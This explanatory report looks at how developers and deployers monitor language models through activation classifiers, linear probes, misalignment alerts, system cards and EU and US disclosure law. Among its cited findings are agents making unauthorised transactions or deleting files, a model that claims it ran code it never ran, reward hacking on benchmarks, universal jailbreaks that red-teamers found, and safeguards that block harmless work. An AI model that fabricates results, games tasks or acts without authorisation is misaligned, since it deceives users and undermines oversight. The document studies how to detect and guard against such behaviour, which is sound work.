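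OpenAI runs activation classifiers for customers while the model is writing. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has judged the content, then blocks the answer or resumes. Other activation classifiers help identify conversations about biological, chemical or cyber risks, which a language model then checks against OpenAI's policy.

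The full GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI did not report a false-positive rate with these figures or say how much the activation classifiers contributed.

With Astra, OpenAI also began running a misalignment monitor on customers' agents, meant to catch an agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked. OpenAI modelled the monitor on its internal system, but says it reviews the agent's written reasoning, actions, inputs and outputs, and doesn't mention activations. Whether activations would add much is an open question, because OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

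### What customers receive

According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for API customers, the API returns an error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation` if this monitor blocks a request before the answer begins. Customers can also subscribe to alerts. Each alert contains only an ID, which the customer's software uses to look up the details.

Deployers can look up few details about an alert. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, the record contains the time, the model's name, ID numbers for the alert, request and response, and whether OpenAI registered a block. It also gives one of four categories: potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, or "other". A short "reason" describes the category in words, but is empty for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain. The record doesn't include a score or show what triggered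 the alert.

How much protection a customer gets depends on how its software connects to the model.

| Type of request | Alerts | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a mechanism that links successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a mechanism | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The monitor runs alongside the agent, so it may alert the customer only after the agent has sent data or deleted a file. OpenAI advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. It also warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history, so customers need their own records to work out what went wrong.

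OpenAI customers that serve many people can label each end user with a "safety identifier", and OpenAI sends these customers warning and deactivation notices for those identifiers. This helps a customer such as an insurer deal with one abusive user without losing access for everyone else.

Some APIs provide moderation scores or token probabilities. A moderation score usually rates a piece of text, so it's a form of text monitoring. A token probability is the model's estimate of how likely a particular token is to come next. Because the model calculates it from its final activation, it reveals a little about the internal state, but it doesn't measure whether a request is dangerous.

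### Taking the monitor on trust

An insurer that has received no alerts for a month can't tell whether its agents behaved well or the monitor missed something. It could stage some misbehaviour to test the monitor, but each test would show only whether the monitor raised an alert. Staging dangerous requests would also be risky, because OpenAI can suspend or ban accounts that its systems associate with serious misuse.

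The developer's public account may not show how well its monitoring works either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes at length how the company monitors its internal use of its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the internal version of the report's section on misalignment. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

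This review was fairly light and based only on the report. Anthropic could veto it or remove parts, although Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing. The finding also doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring of customers' traffic is weak. But it is a documented case in which outsiders with more information had a lower opinion of a developer's monitoring, and a customer relying on published descriptions would not have known what they knew. The review also suggests a partial remedy, in which an independent organisation inspects the monitor on customers' behalf while the developer keeps it private.

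Inspection wouldn't change what the monitor is built to detect, though. Google's published probes detect cyberattacks, Anthropic's published probes detect attempts to obtain biological weapons, and OpenAI's activation classifiers focus on the same fields. Developers have good reason to put these dangers first, but an insurer is more likely to lose money because its agent promises cover that a policy excludes, and a monitor for cyberattacks won't catch that. OpenAI's misalignment monitor is closer to the insurer's concerns, but a mistaken promise doesn't fit any of its three named categories.

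False alarms also harm customers. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledged that they could hinder harmless users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some not obviously related to cybersecurity. Vetted security and biology organisations can apply for looser restrictions, but the insurer would not obviously qualify.

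### What a central monitor does better

Even if the insurer could run its own copy of the monitor, it would have trouble keeping that copy current. OpenAI trains and tunes activation classifiers separately for each model. A developer can switch to a new model and a new classifier at the same time. The insurer would have to replace its copy the same day, and it may not know that the model has changed.

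The developer can also fix a weakness for all customers at once. While testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different requests. It succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards running, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. If customers ran their own copies of the safeguards, each would have to install the improved version, and an attacker could look for a customer that hadn't.

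The developer also has the advantage of seeing traffic from many customers. OpenAI worries about attackers who break a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them across sessions, accounts and products. If ten companies each receive one step, none has much reason to be suspicious. The developer has a chance of connecting the steps, and OpenAI runs automated systems that search for patterns across conversations.

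Finally, a developer that runs the monitor can keep it secret. OpenAI's system cards summarise an internal report on its safeguards and omit details that could help attackers. OpenAI let testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, see the exact wording of its policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI reports that they found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The testing included no comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked this information, so it doesn't measure how much secrecy helps, but it suggests that the safeguards would be fragile if the same information became public.

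These advantages matter most for attacks that are rare, dangerous and similar across customers. They matter much less for the insurer's mistaken promises, which don't involve coordinated attackers and which the insurer knows far more about than the developer does.

### A score for a property the customer chooses

Under an intermediate arrangement, the customer would decide what to monitor and the developer would do the monitoring. The insurer might ask the developer to detect when the model is guessing about what the policy covers, and send it a few hundred labelled conversations. The developer would train a probe on them, keep the probe private and return a score between 0 and 1 with each answer. It would also publish how many bad cases the probe catches and how many harmless ones it flags at a range of thresholds. The insurer could then choose a threshold to suit its costs.

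The insurer wouldn't have to take those error rates on trust, because it could keep some labelled conversations back and use them as a test. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent harmless conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so a clean result on n conversations supports, with 95% confidence, a false-positive rate below about 3/n. To show that the rate is under 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 harmless conversations, which it could easily collect. Bad cases are scarcer. If the probe caught all 30 of the insurer's examples, it might still miss up to about 10% of such cases in future.

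This test wouldn't show how the developer produced the score, so the developer could use a text monitor instead of a probe without the insurer knowing. That might not matter much if the score was accurate on the insurer's own cases.

Running the probes would take little computing power. A thousand linear probes for a model with 4,096-dimensional activations have about 4 million parameters in total, and each would run on only one customer's traffic. Providing the service would be harder, because the developer would have to handle customers' labelled data, refit every probe for each new model and take responsibility for the published error rates. It would also have to accept that returning scores leaks some information about the model and the probe.

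OpenAI's alerts are the closest of the systems above to this design. OpenAI can already deliver results to the right customer and link them to particular requests. But customers can't specify a property to monitor, and the alerts contain a category instead of a score and don't include an error rate.

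## The case for documents alone: model cards, system cards and legal duties

A developer that supplies a probe or runs a monitor has to keep it working as its models change, which is a much larger commitment than providing a written description. On the documents-alone view, developers should tell deployers what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails, and deployers should decide how to monitor it. Few people argue for this position explicitly, but it is close to what the law requires and what most developers do.

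The main argument for relying on documents alone is that deployers can prevent many problems without looking inside the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of its models in simulated workplaces designed to induce mistakes. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in only 7.4% when it had written instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. A bank whose agent prepares payments could add similar instructions the same day, without access to activations.

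### What a model card contains

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a standard description of one or two pages. The proposal was a response to failures that people had discovered only after companies put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women.

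A model card has nine sections: basic details such as the developer and version, intended uses, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the results broken down by group, because an average can hide a serious failure. If a face detector misses 5% of faces from a group that makes up 90% of users, and 55% of faces from the remaining users, its overall miss rate is only 10%.

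One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards describes a classifier that detects smiles in photos. Its reports of smiles were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A deployer could conclude from the card alone that the classifier was good enough for finding cheerful holiday photos but not for uses where such mistakes would matter. The other card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one handled them more equitably. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that every new version needs an updated card.

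They asked for little information about a model's internals. They listed interpretability methods only as optional additions. One is TCAV, which is related to the linear probe and measures how much a model's output depends on a human concept. They also did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended other checks, including third-party audits.

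There is some evidence that people use cards when they choose a model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. But choosing a model is a different task from monitoring it afterwards.

### From models to systems

A system card describes a model together with the safeguards and products around it. The same weights can behave differently in two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, so a description of the weights alone would not distinguish them. Fable has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

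Anthropic therefore ran its audit of the models' behaviour again with the safeguards switched on. When a classifier blocks Fable, the system can pass the conversation to an older Claude model, and Anthropic found that this made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the older model was less well aligned. This finding is useful to deployers. The switch between models would also complicate any monitoring of activations, because a probe fitted to Fable would give meaningless scores for the part of a conversation that another model had written.

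System cards are also easy to correct. Within four weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised health results affected by a misconfigured test, clarified the limits of its alignment tests and added appendices on new products. Customers did not have to change their software for any of these updates.

### Reporting a reading without handing over the instrument

Recent system cards include findings about the model's internal states. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has sections on probes for emotions and on whether the model recognised that it was being tested without saying so. For the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text. A Claude model used the NLA to review transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning. It looked for places where the original model's internal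 state differed from what that model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

In one transcript, a user asked the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. The model had no way to run code, but it wrote two strategies and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. The NLA's description at those words was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". In another pattern, which a bank with a payments agent would want to detect, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it.

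The card doesn't give the bank a way to do so. It shows examples of only two of the ten patterns and gives no error rates for the NLA, which Anthropic has not released. All the activations in this part of the card came from an early snapshot of the model, so the readings don't directly describe the version that customers use. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment, but a reader can't repeat the analysis to check.

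OpenAI's card also describes the company's activation classifiers without giving a layer, threshold or weights. Leaving these out is understandable for a private safeguard, but without them other companies can use the card only as evidence that a monitor exists.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act treats the company that trains a general-purpose model and the company that builds a product on it as two kinds of provider, and it calls for documents at both stages. A bank that builds its own agent on someone else's model could be both the agent's provider and its deployer.

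The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, sets out the main duty for models. Under Article 53(1)(b), a provider must give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations. The duty is subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. A developer that didn't want to share a probe could therefore try to rely on these protections, even if a court accepted that a probe counted as "information".

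The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists 11 items as the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input formats and information about the training data. Activations and probes aren't on the list. The closest item is the "technical means" needed to integrate the model into a system, such as instructions and tools, but a company can integrate a model without a probe. Error rates, which were central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal, aren't listed either, although the general duty to explain limitations may cover them.

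The Act also exempts models from the documentation duty if they have a free and open-source licence and their weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. So a bank that downloads a smaller open model may have no legal right to documentation, though it could run a probe on the model. An insurer that builds its own system on a closed model through an API is entitled to the documentation but couldn't run a probe.

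Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping documentation up to date and providing the relevant parts to companies that build on their models. The code's Model Documentation Form sets a standard format for the information required by the Act's annexes, which makes documents easier to compare but doesn't extend the duty to activations or probes. The Commission can amend Annex XII as technology develops, so it could add error rates or a description of available monitoring tools. Requiring the tools themselves would be harder to justify, because Article 53 refers only to information and documentation.

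More detailed duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. A payments agent or a service that answers questions about insurance policies might well fall outside this category. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that cover accuracy, what could reduce it, human oversight measures, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs. Article 13 doesn't require providers to build a probe into the system, but if they had built one as an oversight measure, the instructions would have to describe it.

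Deployers must then follow those instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists competent human oversight and keeping logs for at least six months among their duties. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The provider's document therefore largely determines what the deployer has to monitor. If it covers only prompts and outputs, the deployer has no reason under Article 26 to monitor anything else.

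These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The same dates apply to Article 13.

Article 25(4) comes closest to requiring an instrument. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model used in it must specify in writing the necessary information, capabilities and "technical access". CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let the provider comply fully with the Act. A contract under Article 25(4) could include a probe or a stream of scores, but a supplier could argue that neither is necessary because no other article requires anyone to monitor activations. The Act also exempts some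 suppliers that use free and open-source licences, and a bank that has downloaded a model may have nobody to sign a contract with.

### California and New York

The American state laws on frontier AI mainly address catastrophic risks, and they require developers to publish information rather than supply it to deployers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets.

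The California law allows developers to include this report in a system card, which gives them a legal reason to keep publishing such cards. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both that law and the EU code of practice.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most such reports. Neither law requires developers to publish activations or probes, or to give deployers more information than the public gets. If an insurer is worried that its AI agent promises customers coverage that their policies exclude, it will probably find little about that problem in a report on catastrophic risk.

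### Source attributes in American health software

US health regulators went further by requiring developers to supply information to the people who use a prediction. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies health-record software, revised its criteria for "decision support interventions", tools that help clinicians make decisions. Under this rule, HTI-1, developers that supply predictive tools with certified software must also supply "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose, inputs, known unsuitable uses, validation and measured performance, and how the developer will maintain the tool and check that it remains valid. Information about maintenance and continued validity is particularly relevant to a probe, because a probe can lose accuracy without any visible sign.

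The rule covered certified software, which supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals and in 78% of doctors' offices, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. A doctor who saw a prediction that a patient was at risk of sepsis could look up how the developer had tested the tool and on which patients.

The same office then proposed to drop the requirement through a rule called HTI-5, which would "fully remove" what the office now calls AI model cards, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes this as part of a plan to eliminate or revise more than half of the certification criteria. ASTP/ONC published the proposal on 29 December 2025 and accepted comments until 27 February 2026. In August 2026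 it still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule, so the requirement was still in effect.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes the change to the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The deregulation policy has no bearing on whether the cards work. The lack of demonstrated utility is a serious challenge to relying on documents, because a document helps only if someone reads it and acts differently as a result. But it doesn't show that the cards fail to help patients, and the rule had been final for only two years.

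### Attribution drift in cloud services

Unlike a document, a cloud monitoring service can automatically alert customers when a model begins to rely on different information. Cloud companies offer this for conventional machine-learning models, whose inputs are columns in a table. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* describes a service that looks for several kinds of change, including changes in feature attributions, and alerts the model's owner.

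The first step is to record a baseline. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* uses Shapley values, which measure a feature's effect on the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. The service combines the values from many cases into one number per feature, for example by averaging their absolute sizes so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. If class rank raises one applicant's score by 0.6 and lowers another's by 0.6, the average absolute size is 0.6, while the ordinary average is 0, which would suggest that class rank has no influence.

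The service then compares the order of the features in live use with their order in the baseline:

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here a(f) is the attribution of feature f in the baseline, and f_i and f′_i are the features in position i of the baseline and live rankings, respectively. The logarithm makes the top positions count most. The result is 1 if the two rankings match.

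In the college-admissions example from AWS, the baseline attributions are 0.70 for SAT scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The denominator is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.04. In live use, class rank moves to the top, grades stay second and SAT scores drop to third. The numerator becomes 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.72, and the ratio is 0.69, which is below the alert level of 0.90.

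The same formula misses smaller changes. If grades overtake SAT scores and class rank stays last, the ratio is 0.93 and there is no alert, although the model's most important input has changed. The live attributions affect the ratio only through their order, so if the attribution for SAT scores fell from 0.70 to 0.51 and the one for grades stayed at 0.50, the ratio would still be 1.

This is only a partial precedent for language models, whose inputs aren't columns in a table. The customer also normally owns the model and creates the baseline from its own data, so nobody has to share anything confidential. But these services show that a recorded baseline can become a routine product when software regularly compares it with live data and raises an alert under a fixed rule. Printing the same three attributions in a model card would not provide that comparison or alert.

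### How far documents can go

Documents are cheaper than maintaining monitors for thousands of customers. They are also fairly safe to publish. An attacker who learns that Anthropic can sometimes use activations to detect fabricated results still doesn't know which activations to manipulate.

The claim that documents make models easy to compare is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues imagined cards of a page or two in a standard format, but the Fable and Mythos card runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards generally can't be compared directly with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. If one company's own cards are hard to compare, a bank will have more trouble comparing cards from two companies.

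A more basic problem is that a document describes cases the developer has already examined. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8% of the time without the approval policy and 4.3% with it. A bank can reasonably conclude from these figures that people should approve large payments, but it can't use them to identify a particular bad payment. It also can't use them to estimate how many bad payments to expect in a month, because OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult.

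The bank could use the document to design a text monitor that flags problems. Whether that is enough depends on how often a model's activations show a problem that its text doesn't.

### A card for a probe

A deployer that receives a probe will also need a document describing it. Mitchell and colleagues' model card format already includes the model version, decision threshold and evaluation data. Mitchell and colleagues also suggested that digital cards include a slider showing performance at different thresholds, which would help deployers with different tolerances for false alarms, such as a bank and an insurer. A probe's document also needs some entries that an ordinary model card lacks.

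| Entry | Example for a probe that detects harmful requests | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | An identifier for the weights, run at 16 bits per number | The deployer may attach the probe to a different model |
| Layer | Residual stream after layer 16 of 32 | The scores are meaningless |
| Token position | Average over the last 8 tokens of the prompt | The scores are on the wrong scale or miss the relevant text |
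| Test data | 2,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless prompts, with their languages, lengths and sources | The deployer can't judge whether the results apply to its traffic |
| Threshold | 1.3, with the catch rate and false-positive rate there and at nearby values | The deployer can't predict how many alarms it will get |
| Unsuitable uses | Prompts over 4,000 tokens; conversations with several turns | The deployer may rely on the probe where nobody has tested it |
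| Expiry condition | Any change of weights or number format, until the probe passes a repeat test | The probe may keep producing scores after it has stopped working |

The details in the middle column are invented, but a developer who has trained a probe would have most of the real ones. Gemma Scope 2 already identifies the model, layer and position for each of its sparse autoencoders.

The expiry condition takes the most work, because a date alone isn't enough. A probe could work for years if the model never changes, but fail as soon as the bank fine-tunes it. A better condition would be a test the bank can run. The developer could supply 200 prompts with the score the probe gave each one on the original model. An unchanged model, run in the same way, should reproduce those scores almost exactly. After fine-tuning, the bank would run the prompts again and stop using the probe if more than,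 say, four scores had crossed the threshold in either direction.

That number would have to come from experiments on fine-tuned models. Even then, the probe could give the right scores on the developer's 200 prompts but fail on the bank's correspondence, so the bank should add some labelled examples of its own. Supplying the prompts and scores also goes beyond describing the model, because the bank uses them as reference data to check the probe.

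If the developer ran the probe and sent the insurer scores, the insurer would need a shorter card. It would have no use for the layer and token position, but would still need the model version, test data, error rates at each threshold and expiry condition. It would also need a new card whenever the developer changed the model or the probe, ideally before receiving scores from the new version.

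## The case for deployers building their own monitors

A developer that supplies a probe has decided what the probe should detect, and a bank that deploys the model might have chosen something else. The bank knows which of its agent's actions it can't reverse, which frauds its customers face and how many alarms its staff can investigate in a day. It also has the only copy of its fine-tuned model, which a probe has to fit. On this view, developers should concentrate on providing what deployers lack, mainly examples of failures and working training code, and let deployers build the monitors.

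People outside the model developers have already built several such monitors, including two at a bank.

### A bank's probes for tool calls

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes two probes built at Barclays, a British bank. Each reads the activations of an agent's model just before the agent's next step. The tool-need probe predicts whether the step requires a tool, an outside function such as one that fetches a company's balance sheet. The tool-risk probe predicts whether the tool call will be low-risk (a lookup), medium-risk (writing a file) or high-risk (sending an email or changing a password).

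Tatsat and Shater used two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The training examples came from NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset of agents' tool calls. They used Google's Gemma Scope SAEs to turn Gemma's activations into features, and other public SAEs to do the same for GPT-OSS. Neuronpedia hosts one such set for GPT-OSS, by Andy Arditi. They also trained probes directly on the activations for comparison.

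| Accuracy on held-out data | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool risk, always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Tool risk, probe on SAE features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool risk, probe on activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Tool need, always answering "yes" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Tool need, probe on SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool need, probe on activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |

The figures for tool risk look much better than those for tool need, but most calls in the data were low-risk, so a monitor that rated every call low-risk would score nearly as well as the SAE-based probes. It would miss every high-risk call, though, whereas the probes caught 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, while wrongly rating 2 to 3% of the other calls as high-risk.

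The labels are a bigger problem. Tatsat and Shater sorted tools into risk levels using keywords, so they labeled every call to an email tool high-risk. If the bank's software checks each call before running it, it can always get the same label by looking up the tool's name. A probe would be more useful if it could tell when a normally harmless call was dangerous in a particular conversation, but testing against these labels can't show whether it can.

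The tool-need probe detects when an agent skips a tool call it should have made, which a log of tool calls doesn't show. When Tatsat and Shater replayed test conversations, GPT-OSS skipped 34% of the calls it needed to make, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those cases. On the held-out data, the probe also flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool. They didn't compare the probe with the obvious alternative, a language model reading the same conversation.

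They kept the SAEs despite their lower accuracy because an auditor can inspect the features behind an alarm. For Gemma, most of the top features for tool risk concerned passwords and logging in, which makes sense. The top five for GPT-OSS included one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which an auditor would find harder to accept as a reason to block a payment.

Tatsat and Shater then tried the probes on a different benchmark without retraining them. The SAE-based tool-risk probes agreed with the labels less than half the time. In one trading example, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high-risk, although two only looked up information. This supports building monitors locally, because a developer's finished tool-risk probe would probably have similar trouble with the bank's tools, while the bank could retrain one on those tools.

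### Training on invented examples

A deployer that wants to detect a rare failure may have no real examples to train a monitor on. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a way to start with invented ones. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the person who set it wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading software. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, studied it in the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

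The researchers used simple synthetic code examples and a method called difference-in-means. They averaged the activations for each of two groups of examples and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

If a model's activations each contain three numbers, and they average (2, 0, 1.5) on reward hacking and (1, 0, 0.5) on honest work, then the difference between the averages, w, is (1, 0, 1). A probe scores a new activation by how far it lies in the direction of w. An engineer can calculate w in a few lines of code.

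However, w captures every consistent difference between the two groups. If the invented hacks are longer than the honest examples, the probe may partly detect length, much as Google DeepMind's probes could have learned to detect brackets. Goodfire therefore checked which passages of ordinary internet text scored highest. One was about manufacturers that design computers to do well on speed tests, and another about an image-processing system that hid information in its pictures to cheat. Neither resembles a simple code example, which suggests the direction represents something more general about gaming a measure. The bank could run the same check on a probe for fraud.

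Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the model's written reasoning. It also found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts at three common benchmarks for agents. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently. A bank might not mind its agent doing either, so it would need to choose its own examples.

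Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, uses a model's internals in a live product to find personal data in English and Japanese text before it passes the text to other companies, according to the notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees. Rakuten couldn't train the detector on real customers' data, so it trained the detector on synthetic data, and the detector then had to work on real data.

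### Detectors that come with the weights

For a first detector, the bank could use the model's own neurons, as Shone and Dunlap did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, so a researcher can trace what a model is doing through a small number of neurons without first training a dictionary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and that their activity is predictable.

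These findings weaken the case for asking developers to supply SAEs. The bank could use neurons while it has no labelled messages, then switch to a probe once its staff have labelled a few hundred, because trained classifiers are usually more accurate.

### Reading an open model that reviews a closed one

The insurer can't read its closed model's activations, but it can send the model's answers to an open-weight model on its own servers and read that model's activations. The workshop paper *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) proposes this for companies that use closed coding agents such as Claude Code. The open model acts as a reviewer, and a linear probe on its activations scores each piece of code for security weaknesses.

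Wiryadi trained the probe on pairs of Python functions, one from before a security fix and one from after it, covering four types of weakness. The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. With five reviewer models, the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed version in 61 to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

Wiryadi also asked each reviewer whether the code was vulnerable. The reviewers gave the same written answer for both versions of a function 72 to 97% of the time, so their answers were little use for telling the versions apart. Comparing the probabilities that a reviewer assigned to "yes" and "no" worked better, picking the vulnerable version in 45 to 58% of cases with the best prompt for each reviewer. The probe did better for all five reviewers, but its lead over prompts that asked for step-by-step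 reasoning was statistically significant for only one.

This is a modest result, and a company couldn't yet use the probe as an alarm. In practice, a reviewer model is given a new function without its corrected version, so the probe needs a threshold that works on single functions. On the four familiar types of weakness, a fixed threshold was right 72 to 77% of the time, but Wiryadi leaves a calibrated detector for future work. The test code came from public vulnerability records, not from coding agents. The reviewer models had 7 to 33 billion parameters and dated from 2024 and 2025, so a company might do better by asking a strong current model for a written review of the code.

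The insurer could adapt the method by giving the reviewer both the policy and the closed model's answer and training a probe to detect promises that the policy doesn't support. It could do this without the developer's permission or help.

But the reviewer's activations can't reveal anything about the closed model that isn't already in its text. Let Z be some fact about the closed model's internal state, such as whether it knows that its answer is false. Let T be the text it writes and R the reviewer's activations. The reviewer calculates R from T, so

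$$I(Z;R) \le I(Z;T)$$

where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If one closed model writes an insecure function by mistake and another writes exactly the same function on purpose, the reviewer's activations will be identical.

A probe on a reviewer is therefore a text monitor, although it may reveal more about the text than the reviewer's written answer does. That may be enough for the insurer, since a mistaken promise costs it the same whether or not the closed model internally represented the promise as mistaken. A company worried about deliberate sabotage would want to know what the closed model was computing, and only the developer can find that out.

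### Staff and examples

Few banks or insurers employ anyone who knows how to build these monitors, but they can hire specialist firms, which have already worked with very large models. For example, Goodfire modified the software that runs Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, so that it could collect activations in a single overnight run.

Relying on a specialist has its own risks, including that the model's developer could buy the specialist. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If a bank hired Goodfire to check an OpenAI model and OpenAI then bought Goodfire, the bank would lose its independent check.

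Labelled failures are harder to get. Public datasets such as Nemotron, the paired functions that Wiryadi used, and the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues can help a deployer get started. None of them covers the bank's own customers or tools, and the Barclays result shows how badly a probe can perform on unfamiliar tools. Invented examples can fill gaps in the training data, but the bank still needs real failures to measure how many its probe misses.

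### Getting activations out of a live server

A probe also needs access to activations while the model is serving customers, but the programs companies use to run models are built for speed. In *vLLM Hook v0*, Ko and Chen (2026) criticized vLLM, a major open-source serving program, for limiting access to internal states. They wrote a plug-in at IBM to get around this.

vLLM has had its own export feature since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it reuses an existing channel. To speed up generation, vLLM can pass a large model's activations to a small "draft" model that guesses the next few tokens. The export feature substitutes a dummy draft model that just stores the activations. At first it saved only those for the prompt, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now includes an option to save those for the answer too.

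The documentation recommends the feature for training draft models and for offline analysis. The feature writes the activations to files, which quickly become large. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model produce 268 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. If the bank's 100,000 daily messages averaged 1,000 tokens, exporting just one layer would produce about 820 gigabytes a day. The bank would do better to run the probe inside the server and keep only the scores.

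SGLang, another serving program, makes this easier. Its documented options include returning activations with each response and attaching an operator's own code to chosen parts of the model. Such code could also read individual neurons. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a rival tool, points out that the files from vLLM don't include the values inside each layer.

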